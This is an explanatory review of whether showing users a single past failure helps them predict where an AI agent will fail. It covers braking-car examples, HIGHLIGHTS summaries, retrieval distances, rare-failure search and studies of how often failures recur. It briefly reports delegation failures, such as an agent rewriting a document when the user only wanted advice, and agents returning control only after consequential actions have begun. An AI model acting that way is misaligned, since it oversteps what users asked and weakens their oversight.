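# Failure examples as explanations of AI agents, and whether they help people predict where an agent will fail

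## What is a failure example, and what is it meant to do for a user?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include game-playing programs, robots, and language models that use tools such as a web browser. Anyone who gives work to an agent would like to know when it will fail. One proposal is to show them a failure example, which is a recorded or simulated run in which the agent failed in a situation like the current one. Seeing one failure is meant to help them predict others.

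*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers publish descriptions, images and videos of common and surprising failures, partly to set expectations for whoever builds on the system next. It is much less clear whether a single failure does the same for an ordinary user. No published experiment appears to have shown people only one failure from a similar situation and then asked them to predict whether the agent would fail.

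Explainable AI is a large field, but few of its papers test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) bases the figure in its title on an initial set of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* examined 607 papers that do include user studies and found that most lacked such things as a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation (an empty one, used to check whether any explanation would have had the same effect). So most of the evidence on failure examples comes from studies with related designs, in which people saw several episodes, read about a failure, or answered some other question afterwards.

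### A car that has to brake

A trained agent is driving a simulated car towards a stationary car at the end of a queue and has to stop in time. The state is the situation the agent is in when it chooses an action, including whatever it can observe or remember. Here, the state consists of the gap to the car in front, the simulated car's speed and whether the road is wet. The gap is now 60 metres, the speed is 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and the road is wet. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of chess, where one layout of the pieces on the board would be a state.

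The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be written π(s) = a, where s is a state and a is an action such as "brake hard" or "hold speed". The policy can be learned instead of programmed by hand, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state, and training adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. For the car, an episode starts when the queue comes into view and ends when the car stops safely, hits the one in front or runs out of time.

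A crash counts as a failure even if no better policy could have avoided it. Calculating the stopping distance shows whether this one is avoidable. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It has 60 metres, so a policy that brakes in time will avoid the crash, but one that waits until 35 metres remain will not.

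The states from which the agent fails, or fails more often than some stated rate, form its failure region. The definition allows for a rate because the same state can lead to different outcomes. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid of ice and holes and sometimes slips sideways, so the same move from the same square may end in a hole or on safe ice. The agent also may not detect everything that matters. A car without a sensor for surface water would approach a queue of traffic on a wet road exactly as it would on a dry one, while the user could see the rain.

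Failure is harder to define for agents that do office work than for cars, where everybody agrees on what a crash is. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to sort "delegation failures" into 23 categories, and defines these failures by the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. An agent can finish the job and still fail in this sense, for instance by rewriting a document when the user only wanted advice on it. A developer and a user could therefore disagree about whether the same episode belongs in a collection of failures.

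### What the user sees and has to decide

The user of the braking car sees only the present state (a gap of 60 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second and a wet road) and one earlier episode. A person or program picked that episode as similar, using a measure of distance between states. In it, the gap was 55 metres, the speed was 21 metres per second and the road was wet. The agent held its speed until 35 metres remained, then braked hard and hit the stationary car at about 9.5 metres per second. The user gets no success rate, no stated reason and no clip of the agent on a dry road.

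The user wants to know whether the agent will fail here or in the next case, so they can decide whether to delegate the drive, watch it or take over. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formalizes the decision to take over. At each step, the human may interrupt the agent and drive for a fixed number of steps, h, at a cost c. A person who misjudges the agent will interrupt too rarely and put up with bad driving, or interrupt too often and get little use out of the agent.

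Suppose, for simplicity, that a human who takes over would certainly stop in time. Let L be the harm from a crash and c the harm from an interruption. Taking over is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is greater than c/L. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as an interruption, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. So the user needs at least a rough probability of a crash in the present state. The earlier crash is evidence that this probability is not negligible in similar states, but one episode is not enough to determine how large it is.

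Watching an agent while it works is often not a safe compromise. As the car travels from 60 metres to the last possible braking point, the watcher has one second to notice that it isn't braking. Software agents pose the same difficulty at a slower pace. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how these interactions can go wrong when agents return control only after consequential actions have begun or finished. In the user study reported in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many people who used the computer-operating agent Operator did not notice its errors as they occurred. A warning before the run starts would avoid both problems if the user could draw the right conclusion from it.

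This idea has some indirect support. Mittal and colleagues also had 73 experienced users rate written scenarios of agent failure. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice, and people who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. Exposure may teach people what to look for, but the result would fit equally well if people had reported experiencing the failures they were already able to notice.

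The same study showed more clearly that users recall only some past failures without prompting. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific delegation failure of their own, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once participants had seen concrete scenarios, at least one of them recognised each of the 23 categories from experience. This is a fair argument for showing users the relevant failure when they make a decision.

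### Other ways to explain an agent

Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced a decision, such as the gap. It suits single predictions better than agents, whose failures, according to *From Features to Actions* (2026), often build up over many steps that each look reasonable. Written reasons explain a decision in sentences, and a language model can now produce them from a log of the agent's states and actions. A counterfactual example changes the case until the agent acts differently or the outcome differs, as when the same approach on a dry road ends in a safe stop. Summaries show the user a few episodes selected to represent the whole policy.

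The summary method that matters most for failure examples is the algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, designed to pick out the moments when a lot is at stake. It relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent estimates it will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the difference between the best and the worst action available there:

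I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

I(s) is small on an empty road, where it matters little whether the car brakes now or a second later, and large when it is forty metres behind a stationary car in the wet, where that second matters a lot. The algorithm runs the agent through simulations (50 in the experiments) and keeps the five most important states. It cuts a clip of 40 consecutive states around each, so viewers see what happened before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new candidate with the most similar state already in the summary, so that the five clips don't all show much the same scene.

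Amir and Amir tested the clips on people, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. In the first experiment, 40 participants watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and about 12 times as high as with the first clips the agent produced. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the more diverse summaries helped people further in comparing the two weaker agents, the hardest pair, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

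This is good evidence that the choice of clips affects what people learn from them, but it doesn't address whether the clips help people predict failures. Participants judged which agent was better overall, and the algorithm chose clips by how much was at stake, regardless of whether the agent failed or the viewer faced a similar state.

When participants used the diverse summaries to compare the two weaker agents, they often justified their choice by pointing out that one of them got eaten in a clip. They had correctly identified the worse player, but it scored only about 17 per cent less than the other, and a clip of the other agent being eaten might well have led them to the wrong choice. Amir and Amir worry that people will give single events too much weight, and they suggest that summaries should show how likely a state is to occur, which a single failure example cannot do.

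Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem with video summaries. They built theirs on the same principle but selected moments by several criteria, including how often the agent visited a state, and asked people to judge what each agent could and could not do. Summaries with only good moments, or only bad ones, could give viewers wrong expectations of the agent's performance. A failure example shows only a bad moment. It can still be useful, because its purpose is narrower than showing how well the agent performs overall, but a user who takes it as representative will be too pessimistic about the agent.

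### Explaining a past failure and warning of the next one

A recording of a crash can serve two purposes. One is to help an engineer find out why the car hit the queue and how to stop that happening again. Much current work on agent failures has this aim. *ProbeAgent* (2026), for example, ran language-model agents through 347 generated test environments and collected 1,244 explained failures. From these it generated 536 descriptions of failure modes, such as passing a case to a human and then skipping the closing steps the agent still had to perform. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), participants watched animated snapshots of a robot failing and had to name the cause and propose a remedy.

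A user who sees the crash before the next drive has a different task, which is to predict how that drive will end. The example has worked if they predict correctly, and researchers can check this with a failure prediction test. A user can predict failures well without identifying the fault that causes them, or identify the fault and still predict badly. Somebody might learn that this car crashes when it is fast and the road is wet, and predict well, without noticing that it brakes too late. Somebody else might notice the late braking but misjudge the speeds at which it causes a crash. The discussion below covers only the use of a past failure as a warning.

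Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) argued in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that agents working in teams with people should explain themselves before they surprise their human partners. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the timing of explanations in *Reactive or Proactive?*, where 186 participants watched videos of a robot fetching a screw for a gearbox kit. Participants gave higher ratings for trust, perceived intelligence, understandability and timing when the robot announced a problem in advance than when it explained the failure afterwards. But in that study, monitors in the robot's software detected the problem and the robot told the user about it, whereas a user who is shown a failure example has to predict failures without such a warning. Trust ratings don't measure how well users make those predictions.

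A user who has seen only one failure has little basis for predicting others. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) object in *BXRL* that explanations of single episodes may overfit the circumstances of the episode. For example, a user who has seen one crash on a wet road with a 55-metre gap might blame the water, the speed or the short gap, and each guess leads to a different prediction for a dry road.

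The study closest to this format is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), which is about household robots. Its instructions ask people to consider whether they want a robot to pour corn into a pan. They say the robot estimates its chance of success at 8 in 10, that it succeeded at a similar task, pouring milk, 3 times out of 5, and that it failed at that task by knocking over the carton and being unable to pick it up. This failure comes from a similar case, but it is described in words and presented with two success rates, either of which could determine the decision by itself. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed some participants a single failure on video, such as a robot dropping a stapler in the bin instead of a bottle. It studied the effect on judgements of the robot's reliability, which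 is broader than whether the robot will fail on a given task.

Menkes and colleagues came closest to testing the driver's decision about when to take over. Their 160 participants watched five episodes of a simulated highway car that drove badly only in the leftmost lane, then chose in which of two paused scenes they would take the wheel. Participants chose better if they had seen episodes that also helped a computer model imitate the agent better. An earlier pilot suggests that showing crashes can mislead people. Participants had to pick out the agent they had seen from among others that drove quite differently, and those whose summary contained a collision tended to match it to scenes with collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes.

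## How is a failure from a similar state found and chosen?

To find a failure example, a developer defines failure as a condition a program can test, collects episodes, and labels each one a success or a failure. The developer also chooses a distance d(s, s′), a number that is small when two states are alike. When the user faces a new state, the program returns the failed episode whose state is closest. Researchers have built all these parts, but mostly to test agents or to let agents look up their own past mistakes.

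The condition for failure can be simple. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses Cart Pole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre within 500 steps. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) also records the type of failure. Its test for a simulated car on an obstructed track returns 1 if the car finishes safely and −i if it hits obstacle number i.

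An episode contains many states, so the developer has to decide which one represents it. The last state is no use, because the gap at the moment of a crash is always zero. The starting state is one option, and a state shortly before the failure is another. If F is the set of states that represent the failed episodes, the program returns

s* = argmin d(s, s′), taken over all s′ in F,

which means the s′ that gives the smallest distance from the present state s. Some failure is always the closest, even if it is nothing like the present case, so it makes sense to set a maximum distance r and return nothing beyond it:

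```
find_failure_example(s, episodes, failed, d, r):
    best = none
    smallest = r
    for each e in episodes:
        if failed(e) and d(s, e.state) < smallest:
            best = e
            smallest = d(s, e.state)
    return best
```

### Failures that may be flukes

Because the same state can lead to different outcomes, a recorded failure may be a fluke. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the outcome of an episode as c(x, Z). Here x is the starting condition, Z stands for all the randomness that the tester can neither see nor control, and the value is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability of x is

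f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).

One recorded failure shows only that f(x) is above zero. Suppose 9,900 recorded episodes began in states where the agent fails 1 per cent of the time, and another 100 began in states where it fails 90 per cent of the time. The first group will contribute about 99 failures and the second about 90. More than half of the failures therefore come from states the agent nearly always handles well, and the pseudocode above cannot distinguish them from the rest.

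With a simulator, the developer can rerun the agent from each failed state, say ten times, and keep the state only if the agent fails at least five times. In this example, that would remove almost all the flukes and keep nearly all the other failures. Rerunning is much harder with a physical robot, since nobody can restore a kitchen exactly. Lin and colleagues instead run every test with the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's sequence of chance events). This makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have failed under a different seed.

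Testing the states around the failure also helps. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looks for errors in learned simulators and requires each one to be reproducible and to persist under small changes to the input. The same standard would suit failure examples. Lin and colleagues plotted the failures of several game-playing agents and found both solid blocks of failing states and isolated points, so a failure inside a block is a much better sign that nearby states will also fail than an isolated one is.

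### The choice of distance changes the example

Suppose the present state is a gap of 20 metres, a speed of 60 km/h and a dry road. The collection holds two failures. In failure A, the gap was 18 metres, the speed 62 km/h and the road wet. In failure B, the gap was 12 metres, the speed 60 km/h and the road dry. A simple distance adds up the differences:

d = (difference in gap, in metres) + (difference in speed, in km/h) + w × (1 if the road surfaces differ, otherwise 0).

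The weight w sets how much the road surface matters.

| | Distance with w = 0 | Distance with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure A (18 m, 62 km/h, wet) | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 |
| Failure B (12 m, 60 km/h, dry) | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 |
| Example returned | A | B |

The chosen failure switches between A and B at w = 4, when a change of surface counts as much as four metres of gap. A user who sees A may conclude that the car can't cope with wet roads, and feel safe on a dry one. If they see B instead, they learn that the car also crashes on dry roads, and may conclude that it follows too closely. The data can't determine the right value of w, so the developer has to choose it. Counting one metre the same as one kilometre per hour was also an arbitrary choice.

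Another problem with both examples is that the crash was already unavoidable at the recorded moment, whereas in the present state the car can still stop. This assumes that the car ahead is stationary and that this car can slow by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 5 on a wet one. At 60 km/h on a dry road it needs about 17 metres to stop, which it has in the present state but did not have in B. In A it needed about 30 metres and had 18.

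This can easily happen with real test data. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) examined nine simulated collisions of a self-driving truck and classed four as physically unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough. One remedy is to compare the present state with every state in a failed episode. If the car in B held its speed as it approached, then half a second earlier it was 20 metres away at 60 km/h on a dry road. That is exactly the present state, so B would be the closest failure whatever the value of w.

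In its published design guidance, Microsoft advises designers who explain a system's behaviour through similar examples to define criteria for similarity, retrieve the top matches and consider which dimensions of similarity to show. It lists criteria that are not meaningful to users as a common pitfall. A driver who sees A will probably assume that somebody thought the rain was relevant, although the program did not use it. A caption such as "similar gap and speed, different road surface" would at least correct that assumption. Microsoft also suggests including diverse examples that illustrate several dimensions, which here would mean showing both A and B.

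### States that are more than a few numbers

Adding up differences works for a car described by three numbers, but not for an agent that operates a computer, because it sees a whole screen. *PrecogUI* (2026) reduces each screen to a list of its buttons and other interactive elements, with the type and position of each, and retrieves the stored cases whose layouts match best. The agent uses those cases to avoid repeating an error. Layouts are easy to compare, but two dialogue boxes can have the same layout even though one saves a file and the other deletes it.

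A second approach is to compare states using a neural network, which turns each input into a long list of numbers. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways end up with similar lists. Uesato and colleagues used distances between such lists to predict when a simulated humanoid would fall, estimating a higher risk for states far from any in the training data. The network can learn which differences matter, so nobody has to set weights by hand. But users cannot see why two states count as close, which makes Microsoft's pitfall hard to avoid. And if the distance comes from the agent's own network, it may not reflect things the agent fails to detect, such as water on the road.

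For language-model agents, researchers often compare failures by meaning. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) converts a written description of each error and its cause into a vector (a list of numbers). It counts two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which reaches 1 when they point the same way, exceeds 0.8. In a run of 500 tasks with 142 failures, 115 of the failures were followed by at least one related failure, even though the agent had been adding lessons during the run. *Role-Agent* (2026) asks a language model to pick out past tasks that needed the same skill or failed for a similar reason.

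Both methods compare one failure with another, but a user who wants a warning has no error to describe yet. *CUADebug* (2026), a debugging system for agents that operate computers, comes closer to what that user needs. It stores a "trigger condition" with each failure, and the debugger or the agent compares that condition with the current screenshots and actions. A program could make that comparison before a failure occurs.

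### Distance as a number of actions

Two states can look alike and still be far apart for the agent. In a grid world, an agent on one side of a wall is one square away from the other side on the map but may need many moves to get there. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, therefore measure how hard it is to get from one state to another. Their method explains why an agent did not choose some action a′ by finding a nearby state in which it would. It scores a sequence of actions A, starting from the present state x, on three quantities, all of which should be low:

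- Reachability, R = the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity, F = 1 − the product of the probabilities of the actions in A, calculated from the agent's Q-values. It is low if the agent would be likely to take this route itself.
- Stochastic certainty, S = 1 − P(the agent chooses a′ after A). Despite the name, a low value means that the result is reliable.

RACCER rescales R to lie between 0 and 1 and minimises the weighted sum L = αR + βF + γS. To do so, it builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is an action, and explores the branches that have scored well so far more than the others. It estimates S by running each sequence ten times in the simulator and counting how often the agent then chooses a′.

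Gajcin and Dusparic did not use this to find failures, but it could be adapted with a small change, replacing "the agent chooses a′" with "the agent fails". S would then also guard against failures that happen only by chance. In the car example, braking and steering cannot make a dry road wet, so the car could not reach A, but it could reach B by holding its speed for half a second.

The number of actions between two states can be a misleading measure of distance when actions are unreliable. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a state one uncertain action away may take more attempts to reach, on average, than a state several actions away. If an agent on ice moves only one time in five and otherwise stays put, a single step takes five attempts on average. The method also needs a simulator, and Gajcin found that it struggled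 with the number of possible actions in a larger simulation of a city's bike-sharing scheme.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tested RACCER on people, using counterfactual examples rather than failures. The 63 participants who studied its examples correctly predicted 76 per cent of the agents' actions in new states, compared with 71 per cent for the 58 who studied examples from an earlier method, GANterfactual-RL. The difference was statistically significant, but every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show how much either kind helped. RACCER's examples were no better than GANterfactual-RL's at helping people choose between two agents with different priorities.

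### Retrieving a failure or generating one

A retrieved failure really happened, but the closest one on record may not be very similar to the present state. A program can instead generate a state to order, but the comparison between RACCER and GANterfactual-RL shows that it may produce an impossible state or none at all. GANterfactual-RL uses a neural network to redraw the present state as one in which the agent would act differently. It always produced a state, but in a small game about shooting a dragon, only 76 per cent of its states were possible under the rules, and the agent chose the intended action in only 58 per cent. RACCER reaches its states by playing the game, so all of them were possible and the agent chose the intended action in every one. It found a state only 75 per cent of the time, mostly because a well-trained agent would never choose some of the requested actions.

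A failure example should therefore come from an episode that the agent has run, at least in a simulator. The developer can generate the starting state, provided they then run the agent from it and see it fail. Even so, that state may almost never occur. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst cases found so far, tended to produce too many unrealistic or unlikely failures. A user who sees one of these may worry about something that will never happen.

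### Searching for rare failures

A good agent may have no failures to retrieve. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand for about 300,000 episodes, after which a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it on 10,000 random episodes would probably conclude that it never falls.

Their solution, adversarial failure search, uses earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often. They trained a network on episodes from those versions to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the agent fails. For the median humanoid, this took 33 episodes on average instead of 110,000. For the median agent in a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5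 instead of 1,000.

The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions, so it can miss a new weakness. The old failures would make poor examples because the agent may have since learned to avoid them. Uesato and colleagues tested one finished humanoid agent on every starting condition that had caused a fall in training, and it fell in none of them. A developer who updates an agent should rerun every collected failure before showing any of them to users.

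Lin and colleagues' method needs no old training data. It starts from a guess about what makes a task hard, such as a pole that is already tilting fast, and tries the hardest conditions first while spreading its tests widely. With a Cart Pole agent that failed 226 times in 100,000 random tests, it found a failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. It does less well if the guess is wrong. In a game about driving a car up a hill, the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues expected, and their method needed 444 tests, compared with 96 for a rival method guided by the agent's rewards.

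Warner and colleagues applied two newer methods to a commercial truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations. Both add errors to the truck's estimate of where a nearby vehicle is. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause collisions using errors that are as likely as possible. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous of its own samples. In 300 test runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision about 95 per cent of the time and diffusion-based sampling only 3 per cent. But diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more likely failures, while adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern, and hundreds of near-identical collisions add little to a collection of examples. Users would also struggle to apply failures from either method, since someone looking at the road can't see an error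 in the truck's sensors.

All of these methods look for failures anywhere, but a user needs one near the present state. The methods could be adapted to draw starting conditions only from within distance r of that state. The search would still pick a case where the agent was likely to fail, so the example wouldn't show how often the agent fails in nearby states. Uesato and colleagues show how to estimate a failure rate from such a search by sampling the dangerous conditions more often and giving each of them proportionally less weight in the average. In the driving simulator, this gave a reliable estimate of the overall rate from 750 episodes instead of 11,000. The same calculation, restricted to nearby states, could provide a rate to show beside the example.

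### The closest case that did not fail

A failure is easier to interpret next to a similar case that ended well, because the difference between them shows what mattered. If the collection already includes successes, the developer can use the same formula to find the successful state closest to the failed state s*. Otherwise, the developer can change the failed case until the agent succeeds.

For their simulated car, Yaacov and colleagues first look for a smallest set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. The program then moves only the obstacles in such a set. Among the resulting scenes in which the car avoids the original failure, it keeps the one closest to the original scene.

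With 400 simulation runs per scene, this method found cases closer to the original scene than the alternatives did in almost every setting. On one narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42. It was 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures, and 1.03 for random changes. A search usually took between 7 and 20 minutes, so developers would have to prepare these pairs in advance. They would also need a stricter test of success, because Yaacov and colleagues count the outcome as changed even when the car just hits a different obstacle.

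## What can one failure tell a person about other states?

One failure helps a user predict others only if the agent tends to fail again in similar states and the user judges similarity by the features that cause the failures. If a car crashes whenever it gets too close to the queue ahead, seeing one crash helps a user predict the next, but not if the user blames the rain. If a car crashes once in a thousand drives for reasons that never recur, nobody can learn much from the crash.

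Several studies from 2026 measured how regularly agents' failures recur. None showed a person a failure and asked for a prediction, so they are evidence only about how agents behave.

### Does the agent fail again at the same task?

Repeated runs of one task give a rough upper limit on how much a failure example can tell a person about other states, because no state is more similar to a failed one than that same state. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop and web software. A strong agent built on the language model GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent. It therefore had both successes and failures on about 42 per cent of the tasks.

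Even so, one failure on a task is good evidence that the agent will fail that task again. In an experiment with three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6 per cent of runs and solved 45.4 per cent of tasks all three times. These figures limit how often a failure could repeat. If the agent solved every task with mixed results just once in three runs, another run at a task it had failed would also fail about 71 per cent of the time. If it solved all of those tasks twice, the figure would be about 86 per cent. The actual figure is between these two, well above the 42 per cent failure rate for all runs.

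Changes unrelated to the task can alter the outcome. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated some runs after making cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success made a bigger difference, raising GPT-5's share from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. A user who sees an agent fail after a vague request may therefore be able to avoid the next failure by making the request clearer.

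In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a failure comes from the task and how much from the particular run. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 6,727 runs by 17 models, predictions based only on how often the model failed its other runs of the same task had an AUROC of 0.894. Predictions based only on the run itself had an AUROC of 0.726, and combining the two raised it to 0.923.

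The high scores come from separating hard tasks from easy ones. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in only one of ten. Giving every run its task's failure rate as a risk score produces an AUROC of 0.9, but this score can't identify which run at the easy task will fail because all ten have the same score. Programs that watched the start of each run did hardly any better. When comparing runs at the same task in the two largest collections, they scored between 0.49 and 0.55 after five turns or fewer, where 0.5 is chance. A failure example is therefore more useful as a warning about a type of task, because almost nothing is known in advance about whether a particular attempt will fail.

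### Does the warning carry over to other tasks?

The score of 0.894 relied on the model's other runs at the same task, including successes. A user with a failure example has only one failure from a different task, and how far it applies depends on what makes the two tasks similar. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested predictors on tasks that were new to them. On two collections of programming tasks, a predictor that used only the task's wording and source project scored 0.598 and 0.616, not far above guessing. In the collection with 17 models, the benchmark's creators had labelled each task by difficulty and subject area, and a predictor that used only those labels scored 0.826.

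The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite another predictor that reached 0.786 from the problem statement alone. Still, the comparison suggests that tasks with similar wording may not be equally hard for the agent, so a program that retrieves failures by similar wording may pick poor examples.

Within a task, failures tend to cluster at particular points. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied eight agents operating three phone apps and three websites. It grouped screens into states by what each screen does in the task, so two differently designed pages for buying an item count as one state. On average, 60.4 per cent of failures happened in 20 per cent of the states (95 per cent confidence interval 36.1 to 76.2).

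Some of that clustering occurs only because the agents spent more time in some states than in others. In the three cases for which Zhang and colleagues give a breakdown, the busiest quarter of states accounted for 52 per cent of all interactions. Those states would have about half the failures even if every state were equally difficult. A user deciding whether to trust the agent on a given screen needs to know the failure rate there, because a high failure count may only mean that the agent visited the screen often.

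A second experiment gives better evidence that weak states persist. Zhang and colleagues used two thirds of the recorded runs to find the states where agents did badly, then gave the agents extra guidance in those states and tested them on the other third. The share of correct steps rose by 1.88 percentage points on average. It rose in 17 of the 36 combinations of agent and task, stayed the same in 16 and fell in 3. In an earlier version of the experiment, which did not keep the runs separate, guidance in every state had lowered the share by 3.2 points, so aiming the guidance at the weak states seems to matter.

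The effect is modest, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether weak states in one app predict weak states in another. They also found that different agents did well and badly in different states, so one agent's failure is not a reliable sign that another will fail, even on the same screen.

### Does the agent make the same kind of mistake?

Another way to look for recurrence is to compare the mistakes themselves. Of the 142 failures in *DeepEdu-F*, 115 were followed by at least one related failure, 73 by at least five and 17 by at least twenty. These counts show that the same kinds of mistakes recur. They don't show how likely the agent is to fail at a task that resembles one it failed before, because nobody checked how many of the 358 tasks it completed successfully also resembled the failed ones.

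*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a case in which the same mistakes recurred in the same circumstances. In its simulation, a language model directs two workers in Cairo, who buy parts and assemble desk lamps. A numbered seed fixes details of the city that nobody had checked in reality, such as what some of the shops have in stock. Ahmed and Khalil ran GPT-6.1 Sol on five seeds, once per seed in each of three rounds, with changes to the simulator between rounds. In every round, Sol had parts wired too late on seed 11, gave up looking for lights on seed 13 and improvised lamp stands on seed 14.

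Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent. Differences between its three runs on the same seed accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in how many lamps it delivered. Yet in 11 of its 15 runs, by Ahmed and Khalil's count, it stopped looking for a part that was still available. Someone who had seen one of those 11 runs could reasonably have expected the same mistake in the next run, but could not have predicted how many lamps it would deliver.

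How often a mistake appears to recur also depends on who labels the runs. Ahmed and Khalil judged that Sol had given up its search too early in 7 of 15 runs. Two language models labelled the same runs with the names removed, and each counted 14. Ahmed and Khalil built the simulation from Sol's attempt at the same job with real workers, and they acknowledge that this is partly why it resembles the real failures. The real workers had trouble finding stands, so stands are hard to find in the simulation too.

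Judging by these studies, an agent that has failed at a task once will probably fail at it again, and is fairly likely to make the same kind of mistake. None of the studies measured how quickly the chance of failure falls as states become less similar to the one where the agent failed, which is what a user with a failure example would most want to know.

### How people generalise from one example

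Psychologists have studied the user's half of the problem for decades, although not with AI agents. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, was interested in how a response learned to one stimulus carries over to others. He found that the probability of this falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where d is the distance and k sets how fast the probability falls. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2024), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, report that the law also applies to more realistic material.

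Shepard's d is a distance in a "psychological space", where stimuli are close if the learner treats them as alike. The distance a developer uses to retrieve a failure may be different, so a crash that is close by the developer's measure may seem irrelevant to the user.

According to *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990), the law follows if the learner assumes that the example belongs to a "consequential region" whose location, size and shape are unknown. For somebody watching an agent fail, that region is the set of states where the agent fails. Many of the regions that could contain the observed failure also contain the states right next to it, but only the large ones reach states far away. The farther a state is from the observed failure, the less confident the learner is that the agent will fail there too.

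Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a general method that works with several examples and with regions of any shape. The learner starts with a set of possible regions h and a probability P(h) for each. After a failure at x, the learner updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | x) ∝ P(x | h) × P(h).

The probability of failure in a new state y is then the sum of P(h | x) over all regions h that contain y. The term P(x | h) is the probability of seeing example x if h were the true region, and it depends on how somebody picked x. The same model underlies Bayesian teaching, in which a program selects the examples most likely to lead such a learner to the right conclusion.

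### Working out what a crash implies

Suppose the speed and the road surface are fixed, and the car crashes whenever the gap is below some threshold. The user does not know the threshold but thinks 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres are equally likely. The current gap is 18 metres. Before seeing any example, the user should put the chance of a crash at 60 per cent, because three of the five thresholds are above 18.

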